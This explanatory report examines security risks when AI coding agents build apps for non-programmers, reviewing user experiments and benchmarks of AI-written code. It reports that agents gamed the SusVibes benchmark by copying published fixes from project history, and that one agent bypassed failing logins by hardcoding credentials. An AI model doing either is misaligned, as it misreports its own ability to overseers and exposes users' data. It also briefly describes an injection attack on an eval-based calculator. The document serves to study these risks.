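# Security risks when AI agents choose software components and settings for non-expert users

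## How an AI agent builds an app for someone who cannot check it

Vibe coding is the practice of building software by describing it to an AI model and accepting the result without reading the code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced the term in February 2025, and Collins Dictionary made it the Word of the Year for 2025. Its meaning has since widened. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any development in which plain language is the main interface, including the work of professionals who check what they get. The narrower sense fits non-expert users, who can say what an app should do but cannot judge whether its code or settings are secure.

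People who cannot check an app themselves can build one with two kinds of tool. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, inside a program that lets it edit files, run commands and install software until a task is done. An app builder, such as Lovable, Replit or Base44, is a hosted service in which a coding agent builds an app from a description and then publishes it. In both cases, the agent writes the code and also chooses the third-party software, login system, database and settings. A poor choice can expose the data of everyone who uses the app, either by accident or because an attacker anticipated that choice and prepared for it.

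### Who builds this way

Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) reports that people created more than 60 million projects on the platform between its launch in November 2024 and August 2026, and that the apps among them drew over 900 million visits a month. In Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026), 80% of people building on the platform described their roles as non-technical, and nearly two-thirds came from outside the technology industry, including from healthcare.

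These are the company's own numbers, one set of them from a funding announcement, and a project may be something its user abandoned after an afternoon. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) gives a better idea of how many go live. It covers 9,041 open-source applications, each at least 90% written by Lovable or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and reports that 11% had a working public address. The sample left out the smallest repositories, so the share among all Lovable projects is probably lower. But even if only 2% of Lovable projects were live, that would be more than a million apps.

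General-purpose coding agents are spreading among the same people. OpenAI's agent, Codex, had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, and according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), about a fifth of them were knowledge workers rather than developers. The number of non-developers with individual accounts had grown 137-fold since August 2025, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). Both figures cover every use of the agent, including reports and spreadsheets, so they measure how many people have the means to build an app, not how many have built one. The survey firm SlashData has begun to track people without a developer's background who make apps with AI as a separate group, called "builders", according to Bollmann-Dodd's preview of its third-quarter survey for 2026.

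One such builder teaches primary-school children aged 6 to 11. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026), of which she is the second author, describes how she specified, tested and corrected an app for managing school trips, working entirely in Romanian. The tool made significant mistakes, but without expert help she ended up with the app she and her colleagues needed.

### What the agent settles for a booking site

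A hypothetical physiotherapist runs her own small practice and has never programmed. She asks an agent for a website where patients can book appointments and she can keep notes on each patient, and she specifies nothing else about the design.

The surrounding program sends the model her request, along with any existing files and standing instructions. The model drafts a plan and specifies actions, such as creating a file, installing a package or running a command. The program carries them out and returns the results, including any error messages, and the model tries again until the app runs. Jha and colleagues distinguish six levels of autonomy, from 0 to 5, by what a human still has to approve. At level 3 the agent runs commands while a person supervises the session, and at level 4 the person approves only the finished outcome. The physiotherapist is working at level 4, but she can assess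 the outcome only by trying it.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much falls to the agent. A model classified each decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions as planning (what to do) or execution (how to do it). People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. Software professionals were the largest occupational group in the sample, and they at least know which execution decisions exist. For the booking site, the decisions come roughly in this order.

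The agent needs a framework, a large piece of third-party code that sets an app's structure and does part of its work, such as answering requests from browsers. The framework is part of the scaffolding, along with the starting files and configuration on which the agent builds everything else. App builders often choose the scaffolding in advance. According to the programming site Real Python, new Lovable projects have started from a template for the framework TanStack Start since May 2026, and the company's own backend supplies the database, login and storage. A general coding agent makes these choices itself. Edwin Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* lists the framework, database, login layer and hosting provider among the things such an agent picks when someone asks for a bare "starter app". If the framework has a security hole, an attacker who learns to exploit it has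 a way into every unrepaired site built on it, and does not need to know about the physiotherapist in particular.

The agent next adds smaller packages, such as one to draw the calendar and another to send reminders. Any third-party code that a project installs and runs is a dependency, also called a package or library, and the framework is a large one. The agent downloads dependencies from a registry, a public store such as npm for the JavaScript language or PyPI for Python, to which almost anyone can upload. Most packages rely on further packages, called indirect dependencies, which are installed automatically even though neither the user nor the agent asked for them by name. An attacker whose package gets in, directly or indirectly, has code running inside the app that can read whatever the app can read. That code may also run earlier, during installation, on the machine where the agent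 is working.

The agent chooses acceptable versions of each package and writes them, with the package names, into the manifest, the file that lists a project's dependencies. Old versions often contain security flaws that their developers have since fixed, and many of these flaws have an entry, called a CVE, in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The catalogue is meant to help defenders know what to update, but attackers also read it, so they don't have to discover a flaw themselves when a site runs an affected version.

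The agent then decides how login works, including whether patients need an account, how the site checks a password, and how long a visitor stays signed in. If the login is weak, the site may treat an attacker who gets past it as a patient or as the physiotherapist. The site also needs a key to reach its database. If the agent puts a key with full rights into the code that every visitor's browser downloads, anyone who looks through that code can copy or delete all the records without logging in.

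Access rules determine who may read or change each record, and some databases can enforce them row by row (row-level security). For example, a patient should see only her own appointments. Without that rule, anyone with an account, and sometimes anyone without one, can read the whole practice's notes.

The last decisions are about hosting and visibility. The agent or the app builder decides whose computers run the site and where the site keeps its passwords for other services. An attacker who finds those passwords can send email in the clinic's name or run programs at its expense. Someone or something must also decide whether the finished app is public or invitation-only. Patients must be able to reach a booking page, but if a page of treatment notes is public by mistake, anyone who comes across the address can read it without hacking the site.

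### Component, name and version, setting

These decisions are of three kinds, and each goes wrong in a different way. The first is choosing components, where the agent decides which framework to use, or whether to use a ready-made login service or write its own. A product that is genuine and fully up to date may still be a poor choice if it leaves security work to a builder who does not know the work exists.

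The agent specifies a component by writing its exact name and version in the manifest. It may correctly decide that the app needs a calendar package but write a name that belongs to no package or to an attacker's package, or a version with a known vulnerability. Even when every component is genuine and current, the settings can still let strangers query the database. Much depends on the default, the setting that applies when nobody chooses one, because users who do not know a setting exists will not ask to change it.

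The distinction matters for remedies because software can check some of these choices far more easily than others. It can instantly compare a version with the CVE catalogue, and it can confirm that a package name exists in the registry, although a registered package may still be malicious. But no catalogue lists the right settings for this clinic, because they depend on what the physiotherapist wants, which she may never have put into words. For example, free appointment slots should probably be public and treatment notes should not.

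### Why a working app is no evidence of a safe one

Suppose a physiotherapist's app has a rule that only she may read her patients' notes. When she logs in and opens a patient's page, the notes appear whether or not the rule is in place. The rule affects only requests that it would refuse, and she never makes one because she has no reason to access her own database as an unauthorized user. She therefore can't tell the safe app from the unsafe one through ordinary use. Opening the site without logging in would be a better test, since it would reveal a page that requires no login. It would not reveal a database that answers anyone who bypasses the pages and queries it directly.

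The agent's loop has the same weakness, and it is also biased towards lax rules. A rule that is too strict produces an error message, which prompts the model to look for a fix, while one that is too lax produces no error. Deng and colleagues found the consequences in live apps. In one, logins were failing with an error from Supabase, a hosted database and login service, and the agent got round it by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password written into the code. The researchers call this a "function-fix side effect". They use "demo-oriented design" for weaknesses that were part of the plan from the start, such as a function called "encrypt" that merely rewrote secret login tokens in Base64, an encoding that anybody can reverse without a key.

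Another app in the study had sign-in code that looked up the email address a visitor typed and logged that person in without checking the password. A comment beside the code said to add the password check later, but nobody did. If the booking site had used this code, the physiotherapist would have typed her address and correct password and found that the login worked, but a stranger could also have logged in with her address and any password. The study also included a healthcare provider's live platform, where faulty access control exposed a large volume of customer information and another flaw allowed full control of the server.

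Expert programmers would not see a missing access rule by clicking through the site either, but they can read the code or send a request that should fail. Checking is a large job even for them, because the median application that Deng and colleagues collected had 8,254 lines of code across 100 files, and the median time between an application's first and last recorded changes was a little over eight days.

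The problem also limits what the more encouraging usage figures can show. Among sessions that produced code, Anthropic found "verified success" in 34% of sessions by people in software occupations and 29% of sessions by everyone else. To count, a session had to be judged to have achieved what the user set out to do and had to include at least one hard sign of success, such as passing tests, committed work or the user's explicit confirmation. A booking site whose notes anyone can read can meet these criteria. The small gap is good evidence that people outside software can get working programs from an agent, but it doesn't show whether those programs are safe.

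### What she would have used instead

The agent's app can be judged worse only in comparison with a specific alternative. Much of the public argument compares AI-written code with handwritten code, which is not a high standard. Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told the RSA security conference in 2026 that manually produced software is "consistently vulnerable" and that disrupting this state of affairs is "a huge opportunity", as The Record reported. The agency's research found that the number of defects per line of code has stayed broadly static, according to ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*. Yet in a blog post published alongside the speech, the NCSC judged that AI-generated code currently poses "intolerable risks" for many organisations. The two positions are compatible because Horne's opportunity depends on AI tools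 designed from the outset not to introduce vulnerabilities, whereas the blog post concerns the code that organisations get today.

The physiotherapist, though, would probably never have hired a programmer. In *Vibe coding for clinicians*, Ong, Livingstone and colleagues (2026) describe many clinical software needs that are too niche to interest a vendor, while clinicians often have little money to pay a developer for a small project. Booking is less niche than most of these needs, so she could have subscribed to an existing service. She could also have kept a spreadsheet on her laptop or continued using a paper diary.

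Her own site lacks much of the protection that a subscription service offers. The vendor writes the access rules once for all its customers and has staff whose job is to install updates, although a flaw in its product exposes many clinics together. The site also creates a danger that the paper diary did not, because someone in another country could read its records. It might well be safer than a spreadsheet that she emails to a colleague every week. People are already replacing subscriptions with their own apps. Nursa, a company that Lovable presents as a customer, is retiring ten subscription systems as its teams build their own tools.

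The data in the app matter as much as the comparison. Ong and colleagues, clinicians who vibe code, sort such tools into three tiers. A calculator for the interval between eye injections, which one of them built for personal use in under fifteen minutes, is in tier 1, where the maker's own testing is the main safeguard. A department's scheduling tool is in tier 2 and needs a second person to review its logic and a named person to maintain it. Anything that faces patients or holds identifiable data is in tier 3 and needs formal validation and an institutional governance review before real use. They also strongly recommend a professional developer's input for this tier. The app that the physiotherapist described in a single sentence is in tier 3. A hospital has an information governance team to carry out the review, but she would have to pay a professional for it, an expense that building with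 an agent had seemed to spare her.

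## Experiments on whether users notice insecure code

Unless the physiotherapist pays for a review, she is the only person who could notice a flaw in her site before patients start using it. Researchers have run several experiments on whether people notice insecure code that an AI model helped them write, but nearly all the participants could program. The best-known experiment dates from 2022, when AI tools could complete or draft short pieces of code but not build a whole app.

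### Five tasks with and without an assistant

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) analysed the work of 47 people. Two-thirds were undergraduates, and the rest were graduate students and professionals. To take part, they had to say what a short loop would output, which ruled out anyone who could not read code. After random assignment and a few exclusions, 33 participants had an assistant running on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and 14 had no assistant. Everyone could search the web, had up to two hours, and knew that the problems were related to security.

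Two raters graded each answer separately for correctness and security. The researchers had written the criteria for each task after reading all the solutions. Encryption code, for example, counted as insecure if it used a trivial cipher, and as only partially secure if it used a proper one but gave the recipient no way to detect tampering. The researchers dropped a sixth task because its wording was too vague. The table gives the share of answers with no security mistakes, whether or not the code was correct.

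| Task | Secure, with AI | Secure, without AI | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% | A trivial cipher, such as swapping letters |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | A poor source of random numbers |
| Open files from one permitted folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% | Following a link that leads out of the folder |
| Add a person to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | Pasting the visitor's text into the database command, so that a visitor can type commands of their own (SQL injection) |
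| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% | Failing on very large numbers |

The group with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks, but the control group had only 14 people, so each of them accounts for seven percentage points. On the signing task, one of the 33 people with the assistant gave a secure answer, compared with three of the 14 without it. The share of the control group that wrote database code open to SQL injection is 7% in the paper's text but 21% in its results table, and the difference between the groups is statistically significant only with the lower figure. When the researchers pooled all five tasks and adjusted for training and experience, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant, but the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The assistant probably did harm, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary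 suggests.

After each task, participants rated their agreement that they had solved it securely on a five-point scale. The average was higher in the group with the assistant on every task. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, those with the assistant averaged 3.5 and those without it averaged 2.0, although only two people without it had written insecure code for that task. Within the assistant group, people with insecure answers trusted the assistant more than people with secure answers did, with average trust of 4.0 compared with 1.5 on the folder task.

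One participant with 44 years of programming experience received signing code that lacked a line it needed to run. He worked out the missing line from the error messages, wrote tests, and submitted the code once it passed them. His tests checked only whether the signing worked, so they did not reveal that the code was still insecure.

### What the more successful participants did

Perry and colleagues also logged every request to the assistant. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced. Participants who wrote secure answers tended to ask for small helper functions, or to write the opening line of a function and let the assistant fill in the rest. Those who repeatedly gave the assistant its own previous output were less likely to produce a secure answer. On the folder task, the participants who succeeded either already knew how to work out where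 a path really leads or learned how by searching the web. The researchers suspect that having an assistant made people search less.

Participants who changed the assistant's "temperature", a setting for how varied its output is, also did better. On the encryption task, 20% of them gave insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who left it alone. Changing the setting may have helped, or people who are comfortable with programming tools may be more likely both to adjust settings and to write secure code. On the database task, participants with security experience copied about 7% of the assistant's outputs into their answers, compared with 25% for those without it.

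Almost all of these habits require the ability to read code. Even if the physiotherapist were as distrustful as the successful participants, she could not make the edits they made.

### Why students writing C did no worse

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) got a much more reassuring result in *Lost at C*. They asked 58 students to write the functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory by hand. Half had an assistant, also based on a Codex model, that suggested the next few lines as they typed. Three of the researchers read all the code together, without knowing which group it came from, and marked the security bugs.

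The paper concludes that the assisted students produced severe bugs at a rate no more than 10% above the control group's. The researchers chose that 10% margin for a "non-inferiority" test, which medical researchers use to show that a treatment's side effects stay within an acceptable limit. The measured differences were small, and their direction depended on how the bugs were counted. Assisted students had fewer severe bugs per line of code (up to 22% fewer, in functions that passed the basic tests) but slightly more per function (2.21 against 2.09 in functions that compiled).

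The difference from Perry's results probably comes largely from the tasks. Most bugs in the shopping list were memory-handling mistakes, which people often make without an assistant; both groups averaged more than two severe bugs per function. In Perry's Python and JavaScript tasks, security often depended on choosing a safe library or method, and the assistant tended to suggest an unsafe one. Perry's C task fits this explanation, since the assistant did not clearly make security worse there either.

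The students were also more involved in writing their code. They had two weeks instead of two hours, and those with the assistant still wrote 60% of the lines themselves. Counting bugs per line also favored the assisted students, who wrote about 13% more code, so the same number of bugs gave them a lower rate. But an attacker needs only one vulnerability, however long the program is.

Even in this study, students often accepted bugs that the assistant suggested. Sandoval and colleagues traced one memory error that ended up in the finished code of 24 assisted students. In 17 cases it had first appeared in a suggestion. One student received 69 suggestions containing the error and accepted five of them.

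Perry's experiment is the closer comparison for the physiotherapist, because an agent writes whole solutions for her and chooses the libraries. But Codex has long been out of use, and neither paper's error rates apply to current models.

### Professionals with newer models

Later experiments have mostly used professional programmers and have not clearly reproduced the harm that Perry measured. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired 159 people through a freelancing site, most of them working developers, to build registration, login and a personal list of links for a small website. Participants used the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. The researchers gave each working solution one point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided. The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version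 and 2.26 with the paid one, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Gemini seemed to help with some weaknesses and not others. About 40% of solutions written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those written with AI. But around 95% of solutions in every group allowed cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended. More experienced programmers scored somewhat higher whichever tool they had. One participant said they trusted Gemini's code because they didn't know enough about security to tell whether it was insecure.

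*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence again. Each of 44 professionals did one task with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant then running on GPT-4o, and another without AI. One task was to open an encrypted connection, and the other was to let an app read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. On the Gmail task, 91% of solutions worked with Copilot, compared with 45% without it. None of the solutions the researchers checked was fully secure, with or without Copilot, even though the participants knew that security would count.

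Few of the programmers realised that their solutions were insecure. They disagreed that they had solved the task securely in only 11 of 88 self-ratings, eight without Copilot and three with it. The difference between the conditions was not significant, so the programmers seem to have been overconfident already, and Copilot may have added little to that. The security standard was also strict. Every Gmail solution lacked the same three recommended protections, but a solution could lack them and still be better than another programmer's. Because nobody met the standard, the study can't show whether the more confident programmers wrote better code.

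The researchers also reopened 38 of the saved chats and asked Copilot to review the code and improve its security, which a non-expert could do. It corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified encryption versions but never mentioned the three protections missing from the Gmail solutions.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to how people build apps now. The researchers watched 14 professionals use Gemini CLI, a coding agent, on tasks that did not mention security. At least 12 left security out of their first request, although they had just been interviewed about it. Only two found problems that the task had not pointed to. One saw that the agent's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. Years of experience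 did not predict who would notice problems. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show whether the professionals would have overlooked fewer flaws without an agent.

Experiments with planted flaws test more directly whether users notice insecure code, because the researchers know which flaws are there. In one experiment, described by Bappy and colleagues, Serafini and colleagues altered ChatGPT's responses to include insecure code. Developers often accepted it, including an obsolete method of protecting passwords, though security prompts and guidelines reduced its use. In a laboratory experiment by Oh and colleagues, summarised by Jost and colleagues, 30 professionals were more likely to write insecure code when someone had tampered with their AI tool.

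### Whether the results carry over to people who cannot program

The evidence that untrained people fail to notice insecure code is much stronger than the evidence that they are overconfident about its security. So even if trained programmers overestimate the security of their code, it doesn't follow that untrained people do too, or by more.

The programmers in these studies missed serious flaws even though they could read the code and many knew that security was being assessed. The physiotherapist has neither advantage, so she is unlikely to notice more. But she knows her own practice and might spot a mistake if someone explained it to her in plain language.

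Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether marketing and sales staff could find flaws in an AI model's work. Ten participants read plain-language accounts of data analyses that the AI had programmed. The researchers warned them on every task that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to those who found the most. Every flaw was missed by at least one participant, and some serious flaws were missed by all of them. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Half the participants noticed this, compared with eight out of nine in a second survey that set out the AI's steps separately.

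These were mistakes in data analysis and the groups were small, but participants noticed wrong steps more often than missing ones. This matters for security because a missing access rule is an omission. A plain-language summary of the booking site would probably not mention it, so the physiotherapist may be unaware of the problem even if the app is well explained.

It is hard to predict how confident a non-expert will be that her site is secure. She might assume it is safe because it works, or she might know that she can't judge and have no firm opinion. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code, divided equally into non-developers, novices and professionals. Non-developers were about as likely as professionals to agree that AI-generated code looks correct but hides deeper problems. They were also the only group in which anyone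 reported never checking the code before using it, while about 45% of professionals said they always checked. The answers are self-reported, and someone who doubts AI code in general may still trust her own app too much. However, the results are a reason not to assume that untrained users are the most confident.

Perry's comparison also doesn't apply to the physiotherapist, because it measured how an assistant changed the work and confidence of people who could have written the code themselves. Her alternative to using an assistant was a booking service or a paper diary.

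Fawzy and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no study had directly measured how the gap between confidence and quality varies with experience, and none seems to have appeared since. In a useful experiment, researchers would give non-programmers an agent and a realistic app to build, plant some flaws, and ask them how secure they thought the result was and whether they would publish it. The question about publishing matters because an insecure app puts its users at the same risk whether or not the person who published it had doubts.

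## Tests of how secure AI-written code is

If users seldom notice security flaws, their safety depends on how often the AI's code contains them. Researchers can measure this without human participants by giving a model a programming task in which a particular mistake is possible and checking the code for that mistake. Early tests checked only for security. Later ones also check that the program works, because a program that does nothing can easily pass a security check.

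### Copilot in 2021

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) ran the first systematic test, in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*. They examined GitHub Copilot a few months after its preview release, when it could only suggest how to continue a piece of code. They started from a list of the 25 most dangerous types of software weakness by MITRE, a US non-profit. The types come from CWE, a classification of kinds of mistake, unlike a CVE entry, which describes one flaw in one product.

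For each of 18 types of weakness, the researchers wrote three unfinished programs that stopped where the obvious continuation could introduce that weakness. One stopped just before the code that removes an email address from a mailing list. An insecure continuation there would allow SQL injection, as in Perry's database task. Copilot generated up to 25 continuations for each program. The researchers checked them with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known patterns of mistakes, and by hand where CodeQL was inconclusive.

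About 40% of the 1,689 programs were vulnerable. The 1,689 include programs from extra experiments on prompt wording and on a hardware design language. In the main set of 54 scenarios, 44% of programs were vulnerable (50% of those in C and 38% of those in Python). Copilot's top-ranked suggestion was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios.

Pearce and colleagues checked each program for only one weakness and did not test whether the programs worked. They counted a program as safe unless it definitely had that weakness, so 40% is a conservative estimate of the share that were vulnerable in these scenarios.

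Two of the scenarios show how much the surrounding code matters. In both, Copilot had to write code that checked whether a visitor was a moderator. In the first, 11 of 22 continuations had a password or similar secret written into the code. In the second, the unfinished program already loaded its database password from outside the code, as good practice requires. Only one of 22 continuations then had the flaw. The researchers suspect that Copilot followed the style of the code it was given. The physiotherapist gives her agent no code to continue, so any example of good practice would have to come from the scaffolding.

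### What Veracode's 45% counts

In a similar test in 2025, Veracode, a company that sells software security testing, gave more than 100 models 80 pieces of code to complete, each with a gap that a model could fill securely or insecurely. Veracode then used its static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, to search for flaws that fall under the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of the most critical risks to web applications. The tool found such flaws in 45% of test cases, which is the most quoted figure on AI-written code.

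The figure is therefore a failure rate at points chosen because something can go wrong there. The share of AI-written programs that contain a flaw could be higher or lower. An app contains many such points, but also long stretches of code where none of these mistakes is possible.

When Veracode repeated the test for its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the average pass rate was 56%, up from 55%. Among the 11 new models in that report, GPT-5.5 did best with 68%, and six others scored between 50% and 53%. According to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*, models that reason in writing before they answer passed 56% of the time, compared with 51% for other models, and large models did barely better than small ones.

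An average across models is a poor guide to how the most widely used ones perform. The best model in that round scored 12 points above the average. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, reported that Claude and GPT-6 had taken the top places by late October, though he too described progress as slow.

Static analysis also raises false alarms and misses real flaws, and how much it misses depends on the programming language. Part of the gap that Veracode found between Python (63% passed) and Java (30%) could therefore come from the tool. Nearly all of the code compiled, but the test did not establish that it worked correctly, since a program can compile and still give wrong answers.

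### A calculator that works and can be taken over

Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *BaxBench*, avoided both problems by running each program and then attacking it. They asked models to write complete back ends, the parts of web apps that run on a server and handle requests and data. The 28 small apps include a login page, a shopping cart and a service that stores credit card numbers. Models had to write each one in 14 frameworks across six programming languages, for a total of 392 tasks.

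Each finished app first goes through functional tests, which send it ordinary requests and compare the answers with the specification. Attacks written by security experts follow. Some use only requests that any visitor could send, while others search the app's database afterwards for passwords or other secrets stored without protection. The same tests work for every framework because they check the running app, not its code.

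The calculator, the simplest of the apps, receives a sum as text, such as "1 + 2*3", and returns the result. Qwen2.5 72B, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote it in the Python framework FastAPI. Its code passes the visitor's text to "eval", a built-in function that runs any Python expression it receives. "1 + 2*3" is a valid Python expression, so the app returns 7, and a functional test that sends other sums also gets the right answers.

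The attack instead sends a line of Python that makes the server run "whoami", a program that prints the name of the account it is running under. The calculator ran the line and returned "root", the account with full control of a machine. A real attacker could have used the same flaw to copy or delete the app's data.

When the researchers added security instructions to the request, the same model wrote a longer program that breaks the text into parts and accepts only numbers, the four arithmetic operations and minus signs. Both versions answer 7, so somebody testing the calculator with sums could not tell them apart.

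Of the 11 models tested, OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of working programs, at 60%. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest share of programs that both worked and withstood every attack, at 35%. Roughly half of each model's working programs were vulnerable to at least one attack.

The true share of secure programs is at most what the benchmark reports, because a successful attack proves that a hole exists, but the attacks may miss other holes. However, some failures are less serious than the calculator's. All 28 apps can also fail for mishandling unusual conditions, a type of weakness on neither MITRE's list nor OWASP's. The models are also from early 2025 or before, and several generations have followed.

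### Features that programmers once got wrong

A coding agent often works on an existing project, where it can read the code around it and run tests. Zhao, Wang and colleagues built the SusVibes benchmark for this situation in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025). They started with more than 20,000 security fixes in open-source software and kept Python projects where the programmers had added new tests with the fix.

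For each task, the researchers took the version of the project from before the repair and removed the flawed feature. An AI model then wrote a request for that feature, describing what it should do without mentioning the danger. The agent being tested must write the feature from scratch. Its code counts as working if it passes the project's functional tests (a score called FuncPass), and as working and secure if it also passes the tests that came with the repair (SecPass). To check the tests, the researchers confirmed that the original flawed version passed the functional tests but failed the repair's tests, and that the repaired version passed both. The current edition has 186 tasks, in projects that average 236,000 lines.

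One task comes from Django, a widely used Python framework, and concerns the function that checks passwords at login. The function must refuse any attempt to log in to an account that has no usable password. The safe version first does the work of a normal check, so that every refusal takes about the same time. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a version that refused these attempts immediately. Its login decisions were correct, but an attacker who timed the replies could work out which usernames existed. On a clinic's website, that might reveal who is a patient.

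The same agent, the research program SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4, had the highest functional score, producing working code for 57% of tasks. Its code was both working and secure for only 11.8% of tasks, so about four in five of its working solutions still had the old flaw. Newer models did not necessarily close this gap. In SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its secure share was only 1.3 times as high when Zhao and colleagues compared the models on tasks they had in common.

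### Newer agents on the same tasks

Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI-written code, runs new agents on the SusVibes tasks and publishes the results as the Agent Security League. It uses the earlier edition of SusVibes, which has 200 tasks. *Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) describes two ways the company has had to correct the scores.

The first correction counts cheating as failure. The repairs are public, and many agents found them in the project's history or downloaded them instead of working out a solution. SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 did this on 163 of 200 tasks, and its secure score fell from 64% to 1.5% once Endor Labs removed those solutions. The league also counts repairs that models reproduce from their training data as failures. The second correction removes 21 tasks, leaving 179, because their security tests accept only solutions that match an incidental detail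 of the original repair, such as the exact wording of an error message.

The table shows selected pairs of tool and model, in the order the league tested them. The last column is the secure score divided by the functional score.

| Tool and model | Tested (2026) | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
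| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Cursor, Claude Fable 5 | June | 72.6% | 29.0% | 40% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |

The first three rows come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the fourth comes from Compagna (2026), *Claude Fable 5, take two*. The September rows come from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, and the last row comes from Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. A summary by the software company Uvik covers 24 pairs and gives a median of 72.9% for working code and 14.8% for code that is both working and secure. The best secure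 score in that summary is 29.0%, and the September and November results are higher.

Security has clearly improved. The best secure score in the first edition of SusVibes, from December 2025, was 12.5%, and within nine months the league's best was three times as high. Compagna's statement in April that agents were not getting better at writing secure code is no longer true. But an agent that scores 37% fails to deliver working, secure code on nearly two-thirds of these tasks.

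Fable 5.2's functional score is lower than Fable 5.1's probably mostly because the league removed 63 solutions in which Fable 5.2 had recalled the original repair. The lower score therefore does not show that it writes worse programs. Of its remaining working solutions, 57% were secure, the highest share in the table. But the removed tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest, so the two models' results are not directly comparable. The more of these repairs models have memorised, the less useful the benchmark is for predicting how they would handle a new app.

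A model's score also depends on the program it runs in. Claude Fable 5 scored 29.0% in Cursor but 19.6% in Claude Code, where it lost many points to timeouts and recalled repairs. Compagna estimates that scores are uncertain by two to three points, so this difference is probably real, while the half-point difference between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 is well within the uncertainty.

Fable 5.1 was also the only entrant to securely rebuild the page that shows the error log in Home Assistant, a home automation program. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes how it did so. The log can contain sensitive information, but the original programmers had served it as a plain file, which the server sends to anyone who requests it. Before writing anything, the agent read the code that handles logins and plain files, worked out that plain files bypass the login check, and built a page that requires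 a login. The physiotherapist's treatment notes also need to be behind a login.

*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a separate study in which Ilya Kabanov tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. The models produced working code for 83% to 95% of tasks, and code that was both working and secure for 24% to 36%. The security company Checkmarx funded the study but said it had no influence on the design or conclusions. Endor Labs, Veracode and Checkmarx could all gain sales from concern about these results, but the university researchers behind BaxBench and SusVibes found the same gap between working and secure code.

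### Asking for secure code

The physiotherapist could add a sentence asking for a secure website. Vero and colleagues tested a similar approach on several of the stronger models, using three versions of each request. The first did not mention security. The second added an instruction to follow best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. The third also listed the weaknesses that app was prone to.

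The general reminder considerably raised the share of working, secure programs from the three reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) but made no significant difference to the other models. For some apps, such as a message board, results went from mostly insecure to almost entirely secure with reminders, so the models could write the safe version but did not do so unprompted.

The detailed list gave every model its highest security score, but it generally reduced the number of programs that worked. Only an expert could write such a list, and often even an expert could not foresee every weakness before the app exists.

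The agents in SusVibes already had a general reminder, so Zhao and colleagues tried two stronger measures, using SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. In one, the agent had to choose the likely weaknesses from a list, then write the code with them in mind. In the other, the researchers told the agent what the weakness was. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages of 186 tasks.

| Instructions | Working | Working and secure |
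|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 106 | 22 |
| Agent chooses the likely weaknesses | 93 | 27 |
| Researchers name the weakness | 103 | 28 |

When the agent chose the weaknesses itself, the number of secure solutions rose by five, but the number of working ones fell by 13. Some solutions that had been both working and secure stopped working, perhaps because the agent focused on security and neglected what the feature was for. The agent picked about seven types of weakness per task but still often missed the relevant one.

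The gains are about three percentage points, hardly more than the variation Compagna measured between repeated runs. In the first edition of the benchmark, the same measures produced no overall gain. The loss of 13 working solutions is large enough to take more seriously, although it too comes from one model in one tool.

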